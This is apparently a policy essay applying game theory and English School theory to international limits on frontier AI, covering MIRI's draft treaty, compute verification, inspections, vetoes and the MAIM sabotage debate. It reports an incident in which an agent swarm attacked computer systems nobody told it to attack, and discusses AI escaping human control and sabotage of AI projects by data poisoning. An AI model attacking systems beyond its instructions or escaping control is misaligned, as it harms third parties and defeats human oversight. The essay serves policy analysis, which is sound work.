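At the lower risk, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, the state gains 5 by racing instead of 0. If the rival races, the state loses 8 by racing instead of 15. Both states therefore race and lose 8 each, although both would prefer that neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back is worthless in it unless cheating is punished. A cheat gains 5, so the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty must exceed 5. If inspectors would catch half of all cheats, the penalty must exceed 10. If they would catch one in ten, it must exceed 50, which is half as bad as the catastrophe.

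At the higher risk, a state that races alone loses 10, so it will hold back without any threat of punishment if it is sure its rival will too. But if it expects its rival to race, it will race as well, since losing 25 is better than losing 30. This is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. Verification can be enough to solve it, because each side needs only confidence that the other will hold back. With these numbers, a state doesn't need much confidence, since holding back is the better choice as long as it sees more than a one in three chance that its rival will do the same.

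That result depends heavily on how bad it is to fall behind. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib, writing in Lawfare, argue against racing but accept that coming second "could mean annihilation" if war broke out. If the harm from falling behind rises from 10 to 100 and the rest of the higher-risk case stays the same, each state must be more than 90% sure that its rival is holding back before it does the same. The dilemma is still one of trust, but inspection has to be far better.

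Even at the lower risk, the injured side can impose the penalty itself, without the society of states. If it detects the cheating early enough to catch up, it can start racing again. The cheat then loses 8 instead of gaining 5, a difference of 13, so a detection rate of about 40% would be enough to deter it. The threat is believable because a state whose rival is racing does better by racing too. Pluralists have always accepted this kind of remedy, in which the injured party to a treaty stops observing it. Two equal powers could therefore restrain each other without solidarism, provided they detect cheating in time. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes a similar point when it judges an agreement's stability by how much the first state to break it would improve its chances of winning. A small neighbour of State X has no such remedy, since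 it cannot threaten to race.

Governments act on their own estimates of the risk, and those estimates may differ. If one government accepts the lower figures and the other accepts the higher ones, the first will race whatever the second does, and the second, expecting this, will race too. The less worried government therefore determines what both do, so the weakest participant can be the one with the most optimistic advisers.

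Published models divide along similar lines. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a state's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's weighted by how intense the rivalry is. The formula has no term for a catastrophe that hits both sides, so a government that followed it would race however great that danger was. The formula may describe how some officials think, since defeat feels immediate and a loss of control seems remote, but it leaves out the main reason for holding back.

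*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes the catastrophe in its analysis and calculates how severe it must be before a pause serves each state's own interest. It also reports earlier arguments by Corin Katzke, Gideon Futerman and others that the race is a trust dilemma. In the illustration above, the dividing line is a 10% risk from racing alone. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests in which AI models make choices in strategic situations, uses the prisoner's dilemma for capability races and the stag hunt for the adoption of safe practices.

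*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result. In its model, the winner takes nearly everything, both sides share the catastrophe, and a higher risk of catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which rational states go ahead. The paper's illustration suggests that this can happen because a state that expects its rival to race will suffer the catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it avoids little of the risk by stopping. In the same model, verification slows the race during development but can make the final stage, when one side might suddenly break out, less stable.

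An agreement may not be necessary. The blogger mtslive argues in *America First* (2026) that only the United States can produce a frontier model, and that it could slow down by itself unless China can overtake it. In the game, slowing down does no harm if the rival cannot get ahead. But the United States' lead would shrink while it waited, so this might allow a period of caution without settling what happens afterwards.

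Rendall and colleagues reject the argument that the United States should race to gain a lead it can use to make AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made that argument in 2024 and proposed that Washington could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. They reply that he assumed China would not strike first, that it would give in or could be disarmed with acceptable losses, and that an American government with a lead would use it for safety. They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence now, but think it might start if American officials keep insisting that it already has. If they are right, some of the most useful restraint is simply not provoking China, which requires little sacrifice and no inspectors.

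They are less hopeful about formal limits, which face many of the obstacles that defeated plans for international control of atomic energy after 1945. States might refuse the necessary monitoring. By contrast, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that quite simple inspections would make secret training runs extremely difficult. If so, the higher-risk case is largely solvable, but the lower-risk case still needs some kind of penalty.

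### Harm that crosses borders

Stopping dangerous AI, even by coercion, would arguably be pluralist rather than solidarist, because it would protect states from one another, a purpose central to pluralism. According to E-International Relations, Bull's distinction between the two in *The Anarchical Society* rested on how far rules put order among states ahead of values such as human rights. A government that lets an AI system escape, unlike one that abuses its own citizens, may directly harm other states and could even leave them unable to govern their own territory.

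A pluralist could justify intrusion on two grounds. The first is self-preservation. In 1837, British forces crossed from Canada and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later accepted that such an act could be lawful if the need for self-defence was "instant, overwhelming" and left no time to deliberate.

The second is a state's legal duty not to harm its neighbours. In the 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, Canada, damaged land in Washington State. A tribunal held in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury of this kind in another, and it set rules for operating the smelter. Canada had consented to the arbitration, and outsiders thus regulated a domestic industry without appealing to human rights or a common mission. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* reports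 that many international lawyers think existing law, including the doctrine of state responsibility, already covers AI. On that view, State X could be breaking rules it has long accepted even though it never signed a treaty on AI.

Rules of coexistence are hard to apply to AI because its harm is uncertain and disputed in advance. The Trail tribunal required "clear and convincing evidence" of injury, and had years of damage to examine. State X has not injured anyone yet. Its training run would not meet Webster's test either, since there is time to deliberate and those deliberating disagree. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, claiming to be preventing a future attack, the Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the raid.

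The evidence on loss of control is much less settled than reactor physics. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Barrett's work on climate shows why this doubt matters. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre (2012), he found that when scientists cannot identify the threshold for a catastrophe, states have incentives to agree on a weak target, promise less than it requires, and then do less than they promised. *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* (Barrett, 2016) identifies conditions under which rational players guarantee a disaster they all want to avoid. Nobody knows how much compute would produce a system that people could not control, so every government can argue that its next training run is safe.

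A defender of intrusion can answer that proof may arrive too late to be useful. Some legal duties, however, apply before there is proof. In 2010 the International Court of Justice held that states must assess the environmental impact of industrial projects that may cause significant harm across a border. If courts extended that duty to AI, the neighbours would have a good case for demanding that State X assess the risk, but still not for entering its data centre by force.

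There is probably enough agreement to support a narrow rule. Anomaly criticises Barrett for stretching the idea of public goods to cover bans on cloning and genetic enhancement, and distinguishes outcomes that everyone wants from outcomes that are desirable according to some moral theory. Keeping AI systems under human control seems to be an outcome that everyone wants. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements from the two countries and found experts in both worried about systems that escape human control. Under a Chinese technical standard, companies should be cautious about models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. But the same standard treats content that violates "core socialist values" as a main security risk, so the two governments agree on much less than what each calls AI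 safety. Governments that share a fear may also disagree about the odds, and the outcome of the game depended on the odds.

The cross-border argument therefore holds for the aim of enforcement but not for its means. Self-preservation lets each frightened state judge its own case, and invoking it against the United States or China could end in nuclear war. If states instead set up a common judge and require uninvolved countries to help enforce its decisions, they have adopted what Bull in 1966 called solidarism, even though the rule protects only the safety of states. A pluralist who wants reliable protection from a neighbour's AI may have to accept solidarist enforcement.

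### English School writers on AI

The few English School writers who have discussed AI have not taken up this problem directly. In *Artificial Intelligence in International Society*, Iskandar, Rasyida and Pradana (2026) note that few studies connect AI systematically to the core theories of international relations. They apply the English School theorist Martin Wight's three traditions: realism, which stresses rivalry; rationalism, which stresses law and institutions; and revolutionism, which stresses a universal moral community. They find some evidence for each, from military competition to UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and favour minimum global standards that each country applies in its own way.

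Their use of "Grotian" can mislead readers who know Bull's work. Following Wight, they apply it to the middle tradition, by which they mean an order of rules that states keep by consent, without central enforcement. Bull's 1966 essay associated Grotius with enforcement. Their proposals, which include a United Nations body for AI and new digital trade rules, would mostly be solidarism by consent. They also concentrate on surveillance, autonomous weapons and inequality between countries. In these areas, a state that stays out of an agreement does less damage to other states than it could with an uncontrollable model.

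Barry Buzan mentioned AI in passing in E-International Relations' *Interview* (2025), listing it with biotechnology and access to space among technologies that could overturn the foundations of the study of international relations. He wants institutions that can deal with "shared-fate threats", but thinks narrow self-interest prevails on all sides. He explained this obstacle more fully in *Barry Buzan*, an interview with Brian Kot that does not discuss AI. Buzan sees a world of "deep pluralism" emerging, in which several centres of power each want to preserve their own civilisation and none wants to take responsibility for the whole. As a result, he thinks international society is becoming "seriously under-managed". He also considers today's rivalry less dangerous than the first Cold War and possibly easier to negotiate, because the great powers are no longer fighting over whose ideology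 will rule the world.

A narrow rule about human control might suit a pluralist world, since it asks no one to adopt anyone else's values, but someone would still have to manage it. *Great power management in international society* (2016), by Shunji Cui and Buzan, traces how the special role of the great powers has changed since the eighteenth century, including a shift from traditional military security to newer kinds of threat. If the United States and China set limits on AI and imposed them on everybody else, that would fit great power management better than solidarism. The great powers have done something similar before, though selectively. *Nathan Sears*, a tribute to the political scientist, describes the Sears thesis as centred on why the great powers came to treat nuclear proliferation and biological weapons, but not certain other dangers, as existential threats that justified extraordinary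 action.

Ndzendze and Marwala, in *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations Theories* (2023), expect states to split into "AI communities". The United States seeks exclusive cooperation with its allies, China and Russia build their own arrangements, and many countries stand between them, as the non-aligned states did during the Cold War. Each community might develop quite strong common rules, and even enforce them on its members. Such rules could reduce misuse, because every country that tightens its laws leaves criminals with fewer places to go. They would do much less to prevent a loss of control, because strict limits in one community give its members little protection from a model that escapes in another.

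## What inspectors would need to see inside a state

A race between two states is easier to stop if each can tell that the other is holding back. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could work even if the two powers don't trust each other. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, consider mutual restraint rational for both. Their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, adds that governments can constrain frontier AI in ways that other states can verify and independent auditors can check.

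The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that wants to halt work on AI far beyond human ability, has put numbers on such constraints. Its draft treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. New runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the same figures for the current draft. The limits are low enough to cover models now well behind the frontier, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

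Suppose State X signs this treaty. Other states could try to check its compliance with methods ranging from satellite observation to questioning its scientists. More intrusive methods would tell them more but place a greater burden on State X. The implications for pluralism are again an inference.

### Watching from outside

Satellites can photograph a data centre's buildings and power lines, and thermal sensors can detect its waste heat. Scher and colleagues measure a data centre's size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. They think one with more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with about 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Customs, financial and electricity data can help, according to *New AI safety treaty paper out*, which summarises another treaty proposal.

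None of this shows whether the chips are training a forbidden model or serving customers, though changes in power use give some clues. Outsiders misjudge compute use even at well-known companies. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the compute used to train the company's Claude models have typically been too high.

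Under MIRI's draft, State X would promise not to conceal anything from other members' remote sensing or interfere with it. State X would seem to lose little by accepting satellite observation, since satellites pass over it anyway. But the draft's definition of remote sensing also includes "cyber" and "signals" capabilities. Although members must use these in line with international law, State X might be agreeing to tolerate some electronic spying that it would otherwise treat as hostile.

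### Counting chips and reading their records

Other states can use a register of chips to see how much computing power State X has and where it is. MIRI's draft covers any cluster with the capacity of more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each state would have to gather all such clusters into declared sites and list their location, type, number and connections, with serial numbers where available. It would then have to update the list every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and wait for the treaty's technical body to approve the move. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because very few companies can make the most advanced ones.

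The register would miss hidden chips bought earlier and clusters too small to count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, covers specialised AI chips but not consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors. It also sets aside questions of sovereignty, which would be considerable for State X. The government would need foreign permission to move its own computers between its cities. The register would also show an attacker where to strike. Scher and colleagues say openly that concentrated chips are "easier to surveil and disable if necessary".

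Records from State X's chips would show how it used them. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023) proposes that the hardware report the amount of computation to both its owner and an international agency. A chip could also show roughly where it is by answering a signal from a server at a known location, because the delay in its reply limits how far away it can be. Scher and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough for this, and expect that mechanisms able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Inspectors could already use a cruder method and have the chips connected with slow cables. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables would make large-scale training impractical.

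Companies could also keep the records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its compute by task, user and model, and publish only totals. In their example, research on more capable models takes 66% of a company's compute normally and 20% during an agreed slowdown. They consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, but that may still be a large error. If it let a company with a million H100s misreport 60,000 of them, those chips could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about five hours.

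Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, identifies a more basic weakness. A company can keep perfect records of its declared chips and do the forbidden work on others that nobody monitors.

Chip records would expose commercial secrets, such as how much computing a company devotes to each product. MIRI's draft treaty also allows for chips that the treaty's Executive Council could switch off remotely if it could not verify compliance. The council's only members at first would be the United States and China. If State X's banks and hospitals depended on those chips, two foreign governments could shut down part of its economy.

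### Inspectors in the building

Inspectors inside a data centre can count the chips against the register, look for tampering, and install cameras and power sensors. They can also ask the operator what the chips did last week and have a sample of that work rerun to see whether the results match. MIRI's draft provides for continuous verification of this kind at every declared site, and suggests that inspectors should be able to reach each site from an international airport within 12 hours.

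Rival powers have accepted resident inspectors before. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, recounts that thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Scher and colleagues point out that those inspectors could not enter the factory. They did not need to, since any missile had to leave through a gate. AI inspectors would have to see more of what happens inside, because a trained model can be sent over a cable or carried out on a pocket-sized drive.

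The draft allows challenge inspections of sites that State X has not declared, based on a specific suspicion. State X would have to grant access within 24 hours, and until then foreign officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year. By comparison, in 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year for a nuclear test ban, when Washington was asking for seven (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*).

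The draft treaty limits these inspections. Every member of the Executive Council must agree to a challenge inspection, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of itself, while State X could not. The inspected state also has a say in choosing the inspectors. At sensitive sites, such as military data centres, the draft allows less physical access and more automated monitoring. Hardly any army would accept the treaty without this concession, but a government planning a secret training run would probably choose such a site.

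### Code, models and staff

Inspectors would have to read a company's training code to learn whether it has found a way to get more from the same chips, because counting the chips would not reveal this. Under MIRI's draft, a company planning a run above 10²² operations must first submit all its training code and data, along with an estimate of the compute it will use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and both must approve the run in writing. They may not take data or storage devices away, but the technical body can ask for copies of the model during and after training, and can halt the run if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour.

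Even with a full copy of a model, inspectors might be unable to answer the most important question, whether it would escape human control. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), existing techniques for understanding the inner workings of frontier models are inadequate to verify them reliably to outsiders. Most proposals therefore limit compute as a measurable stand-in for danger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) combines compute limits with audits by setting a compute threshold above which a network of national safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development.

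At this stage, State X would have to show inspectors its companies' training methods, which are among their most valuable secrets, and the finished model, a copy of which is worth even more to a competitor. It would also lose the power to decide which research its companies may do, because a single American or Chinese inspector could block it.

Interviews are meant to catch work that needs few chips and leaves few traces. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that the group critical to frontier development probably numbers in the hundreds, few enough for governments to follow. Under their draft, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics, monitor where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The draft would also void secrecy agreements that stop staff from reporting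 violations, and commit members to offer asylum to staff who report them. AI Frontiers would also let inspectors question employees, and suggests that AI agents could search a company's files for possible violations.

Some people would lie in interviews, and others would be afraid to talk. The draft treaty lets an official from the researcher's own government oversee an interview to prevent misconduct, but the official's presence could also intimidate a potential whistleblower. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware and a new approach might escape notice. For State X, interviews are the most personal intrusion, because the treaty would protect as a witness a scientist whom State X's own law would treat as a traitor for revealing a secret project to a foreign government.

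### A limit that loses force

A government might accept satellite monitoring and a chip register, hoping to avoid further inspection. That could work for a while, but a fixed limit on compute gets weaker every year because companies find ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

Suppose a dangerous capability requires 10²⁶ operations today, and states ban training runs of that size. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, the same capability would need 10²⁶ ÷ 6, or about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, after one year and 10²⁶ ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, after two. A company could then legally build what the limit was supposed to prevent, using a thirty-sixth of the original compute.

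The table shows how many H100s a 100-day run would need at the chip speed Scher and colleagues assume, and how easily they think outsiders could find a cluster of about that size.

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s for a 100-day run | Chance of finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | about 11,700 | Probably good |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | about 1,950 | Unclear |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | about 325 | Unclear to poor |
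| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | about 54 | Poor |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10²² | about 9 | Too few chips to register |

The pace could be slower. Scher and colleagues used an older estimate of threefold a year, at which a run in the second year would still need about 1,300 chips. The pace could also jump because of a single invention. They cite an estimate that the transformer design behind today's language models cut the compute required about sevenfold. 10²⁶ may already be too high a starting point. Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than that, so a ban at 10²⁶ would not have stopped them.

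States could respond by lowering the limit. Inspectors who began with a few giant data centres would then have to visit universities, hospitals and small companies, and eventually check computers in people's homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. Aguirre would let the international agency decide when to lower the limit. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. A pluralist would object that State X was consenting in advance to limits that nobody had yet set.

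The alternative is to stop algorithms from improving, which Scher and colleagues also propose. Their draft would prohibit work on better AI chips and research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. States could not fund, publish or teach research that the technical body prohibited. This might keep the compute limit meaningful, but it would shift inspection from machines to people and their ideas.

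### Inspection and espionage

A pluralist could object that all this is espionage authorized by treaty. MIRI's draft gives the objection some support. The United States and China would each run their own verification using their intelligence services, and the technical body would have to pass all the information it received to both, unfiltered. Read literally, that could include copies of other countries' models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification risks leaking sensitive information. They want inspectors to report only what is relevant to the treaty, but a Chinese engineer who has read an American company's training code would still know what was in it after returning home.

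Some engineers are trying to design inspections that would reveal only whether a state had kept a rule. Amodo's newsletter article *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives the example of a developer proving that certain chips only ran finished models and trained no new ones. In one possible version, the data centre would save records of its work as it ran and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each, a short string of characters that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. The inspectors would pick a few records at random, and a sealed computer inside the building would repeat that part of the work. It would report only whether the result matched the record and whether the work was allowed, so the inspectors would not see any code.

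These methods are unfinished. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, distinguish verification based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure, and report that the mechanisms vary in maturity. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *How to pace the US frontier*, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support an international effort to develop such tools.

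Both sides would also have to trust the sealed computer. *If you can't trust then verify* notes that in decades of arms-control talks, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design both could trust, because each feared that the other's spies would tamper with it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes more optimistically that the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements could be reduced to a level that nuclear arms control has managed before. It says governments would first have to develop affordable methods that protect secrets and build a partial system they can complete quickly when the political will exists.

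Even a perfect sealed computer could test only the chips that State X had declared. To find hidden ones, other states would still need intelligence, informants and challenge inspections, which cannot be limited to a yes-or-no answer because nobody knows beforehand what they will turn up. AMC Insights compared past arms-control agreements and found that deep access helps make verification work when states are most tempted to cheat. But for AI, it considers using more compliance mechanisms more feasible than using more intrusive ones.

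The espionage objection is weakest against a numerical limit on large training runs. Such runs need thousands of chips, which are hard to hide, and a sealed computer could check whether a run exceeded the limit without revealing much else. The objection is much stronger against a ban on research. A sealed computer cannot judge whether a new idea "would materially advance toward" superintelligence, so a person has to read the idea, and that person may work for a rival. As algorithms improve, a treaty that began with a limit on training runs would come to depend more on restricting research. A pluralist government might reasonably sign the limit and refuse the rest, and that agreement could protect its neighbours for a few years.

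## What happens to a state that refuses

A government might sign a limit on training runs and then break it, or refuse to sign and start a run that frightens its neighbours. Punishing it means establishing the facts, declaring that they amount to a breach, imposing a penalty and bearing the losses the penalty causes. Among states, the government that makes the accusation may end up doing all of this itself.

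### Where the veto stops the process

Syria's use of chemical weapons shows how a powerful ally can protect a state even when investigators find it responsible. In 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, appointed investigators to find out who was using such weapons in the Syrian civil war. In October 2017 they reported that the Syrian government had released sarin, a nerve agent, on the town of Khan Shaykhun, killing dozens of people. Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate, which ended the investigation.

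The work moved to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the treaty banning them and gives no state a veto. In 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let its staff name culprits, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The organisation had found the facts, declared a breach and imposed a penalty despite Russia's objections. But the penalty did Syria little harm. The organisation can recommend measures against a violator and refer grave cases to the Security Council, but it cannot order anyone to stop trading with the violator.

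A permanent member of the Security Council can veto its own punishment. The United Nations Charter requires a state involved in a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on how to settle it peacefully, but not when the vote is on sanctions or force. A permanent member can also veto a resolution calling on it to comply with a court ruling. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. Nicaragua asked the Council to call for compliance, and the United States vetoed the resolution.

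An AI treaty could avoid what happened to the Syrian investigators by giving its inspectors a permanent mandate of their own. Compulsory sanctions would be harder to protect from a veto. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, borrows principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, which both leave compulsory penalties to the Security Council. If an AI treaty did the same, the United States and China could each veto penalties against themselves or any state they chose to protect. The United States and the Soviet Union had already disagreed in 1946 over whether a veto should protect states that violated a ban on atomic weapons.

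### Penalties in a treaty

MIRI's draft treaty is designed to settle cases without waiting for the Security Council. If a neighbour suspects State X, a signatory, of a forbidden training run and complains, the procedure set out by Scher and colleagues requires State X to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the neighbour is not satisfied, it can go to the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. If they find a breach, they can order closer monitoring, make State X give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", a term that covers sabotage and military strikes.

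The draft also makes guilt easier to establish. It treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser only has to prove that the training run took place. This is sensible because nobody can show in advance which run would be dangerous.

Leaving the treaty would not help State X much. It would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Other states could still attack it afterwards if it resumed forbidden work. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice and no disarmament. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, kept its reactor, and tested a bomb in 2006. The draft goes well beyond solidarism by consent because a state that joins gives up most of its right to leave if it can leave only by disarming.

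The procedure fails when the accused is the United States or China, because every decision of the Executive Council needs the agreement of both, including the accused. The draft therefore lets any member act alone, without permission, if it has "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, the member should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its reasons, may not annex territory or overthrow a government, and must stop when the danger has passed. The other members promise not to retaliate.

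The Executive Council reviews each attack afterwards, again by consensus. On a literal reading, the United States could bomb a data centre in State X and then block any finding that the bombing was unjustified. The draft also could not make such an attack lawful by itself, because the UN Charter prevails over other treaties, and many lawyers think its right of self-defence does not cover a danger that is still hypothetical. Scher and colleagues answer that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires, and that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent and easier to limit.

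This would be a strict regime for most countries, with a judge they could not block. But in a case against either of the two strongest, the state bringing the complaint would also decide it, as in Grotius. Bull would probably have called the regime great power management backed by a right of private war.

### Threats of sabotage

The central claim of *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is that states may threaten one another's AI projects even if no treaty allows it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state close to building a superintelligence would endanger its rivals, because it could dominate them if it kept control of the system and they might all die if it didn't. The rivals would therefore disable the project before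 it succeeded, and a government that foresaw this would have little reason to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

An attacker would start with espionage. Hackers or bribed insiders might then tamper with the training data so that the finished model was mediocre, perhaps without its makers knowing why. If that failed, the attacker could openly hack the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant. It could then fire missiles, though Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They doubt that a state could protect a data centre by burying it, because a buried one would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

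Critics have attacked nearly every step of this argument. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, since everyone would know that a nuclear attack had happened, while AI projects become dangerous gradually. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that the leading state could enlarge its training runs in such small steps that none seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM does have a red line, the point at which AI systems design their successors without human help. They also think vague threats can work. For example, no rival has tested which cyberattacks on the American power grid would bring a military response, even though nobody knows exactly where that threshold lies.

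A red line helps only if rivals can see a state cross it and still have time to act. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) treats this as a condition for the whole scheme. David Abecassis of MIRI has argued that fully automated research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years, which would leave time for sabotage. A government would have to risk its security on one of these forecasts.

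In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND Corporation commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state would lose its project whether it halted the work itself or a rival sabotaged it, so it might as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage. This is a strong objection to MAIM as a deterrent but a weaker one to MAIM as a way of slowing projects down. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and that rivals would infer its intentions from its defiance.

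Better protection would bring a different danger, because if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI*. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore proposes that governments agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. But a state that expects to survive its rival's breakthrough has less reason to strike first, and two RAND papers favour resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for a more resilient AI industry, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance.

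Delaney put rough numbers on the argument, taking the United States as the leader. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thought it 60% likely to attack hard enough to delay the American project by at least six months. If it attacked, he thought it 60% likely that the United States would back down. Together, these give about a 25% chance that all three would happen. The figures are guesses, but they show that one can find each step plausible and still think the full sequence unlikely.

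Hendrycks and Khoja also disagree with their RAND critics about what kind of act sabotage would be. Rehman and colleagues call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that this describes the bid for dominance, and that threatening to sabotage it is an effort to keep "some balance of power". Neither side uses English School theory, but in its terms Hendrycks and Khoja are right to call this a balance of power. Bull counted the balance of power among the institutions of international society, and distinguished a balance that arises by itself from one that states deliberately maintain. MAIM would begin as a balance that arises by itself, and would become a deliberate one if governments agreed on remote data centres and limits to fortification.

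MAIM would not be solidarist enforcement, because each state would rely on its own spies, judge its own case and protect itself. It could pass only the last of the four tests, and could pass that one because it is meant to coerce great powers as well as weak states, which the treaty procedure cannot do. Pluralists should have reservations about it too. Bull recognised that states sometimes break international law to preserve the balance of power, but MAIM would make sabotage on another state's territory routine. It would also leave the decision to the most fearful government, since any capable rival that panics could start the attacks. That rival could be Russia, which Delaney thinks may have more reason than China to attack because it cannot otherwise compete in AI.

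Hendrycks and Khoja hope that mutual threats will lead to inspections and eventually to enforceable agreements. This is possible because a state that fears sabotage has a reason to show that its data centres are harmless. If the rivals then adopted a common rule and agreed on how to judge violations, they would move towards solidarism. A state might also respond to threats by hiding its data centres.

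### Cutting off chips

A group of states can slow a rival without using force by refusing to sell it what it needs to compete. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up with the United States.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this denial part of a plan to slow AI down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the making of better AI, and because a swarm of agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told it to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outside evaluators check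 that they had, but he did not ask for a halt.

His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. First, companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development, with their governments' help where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

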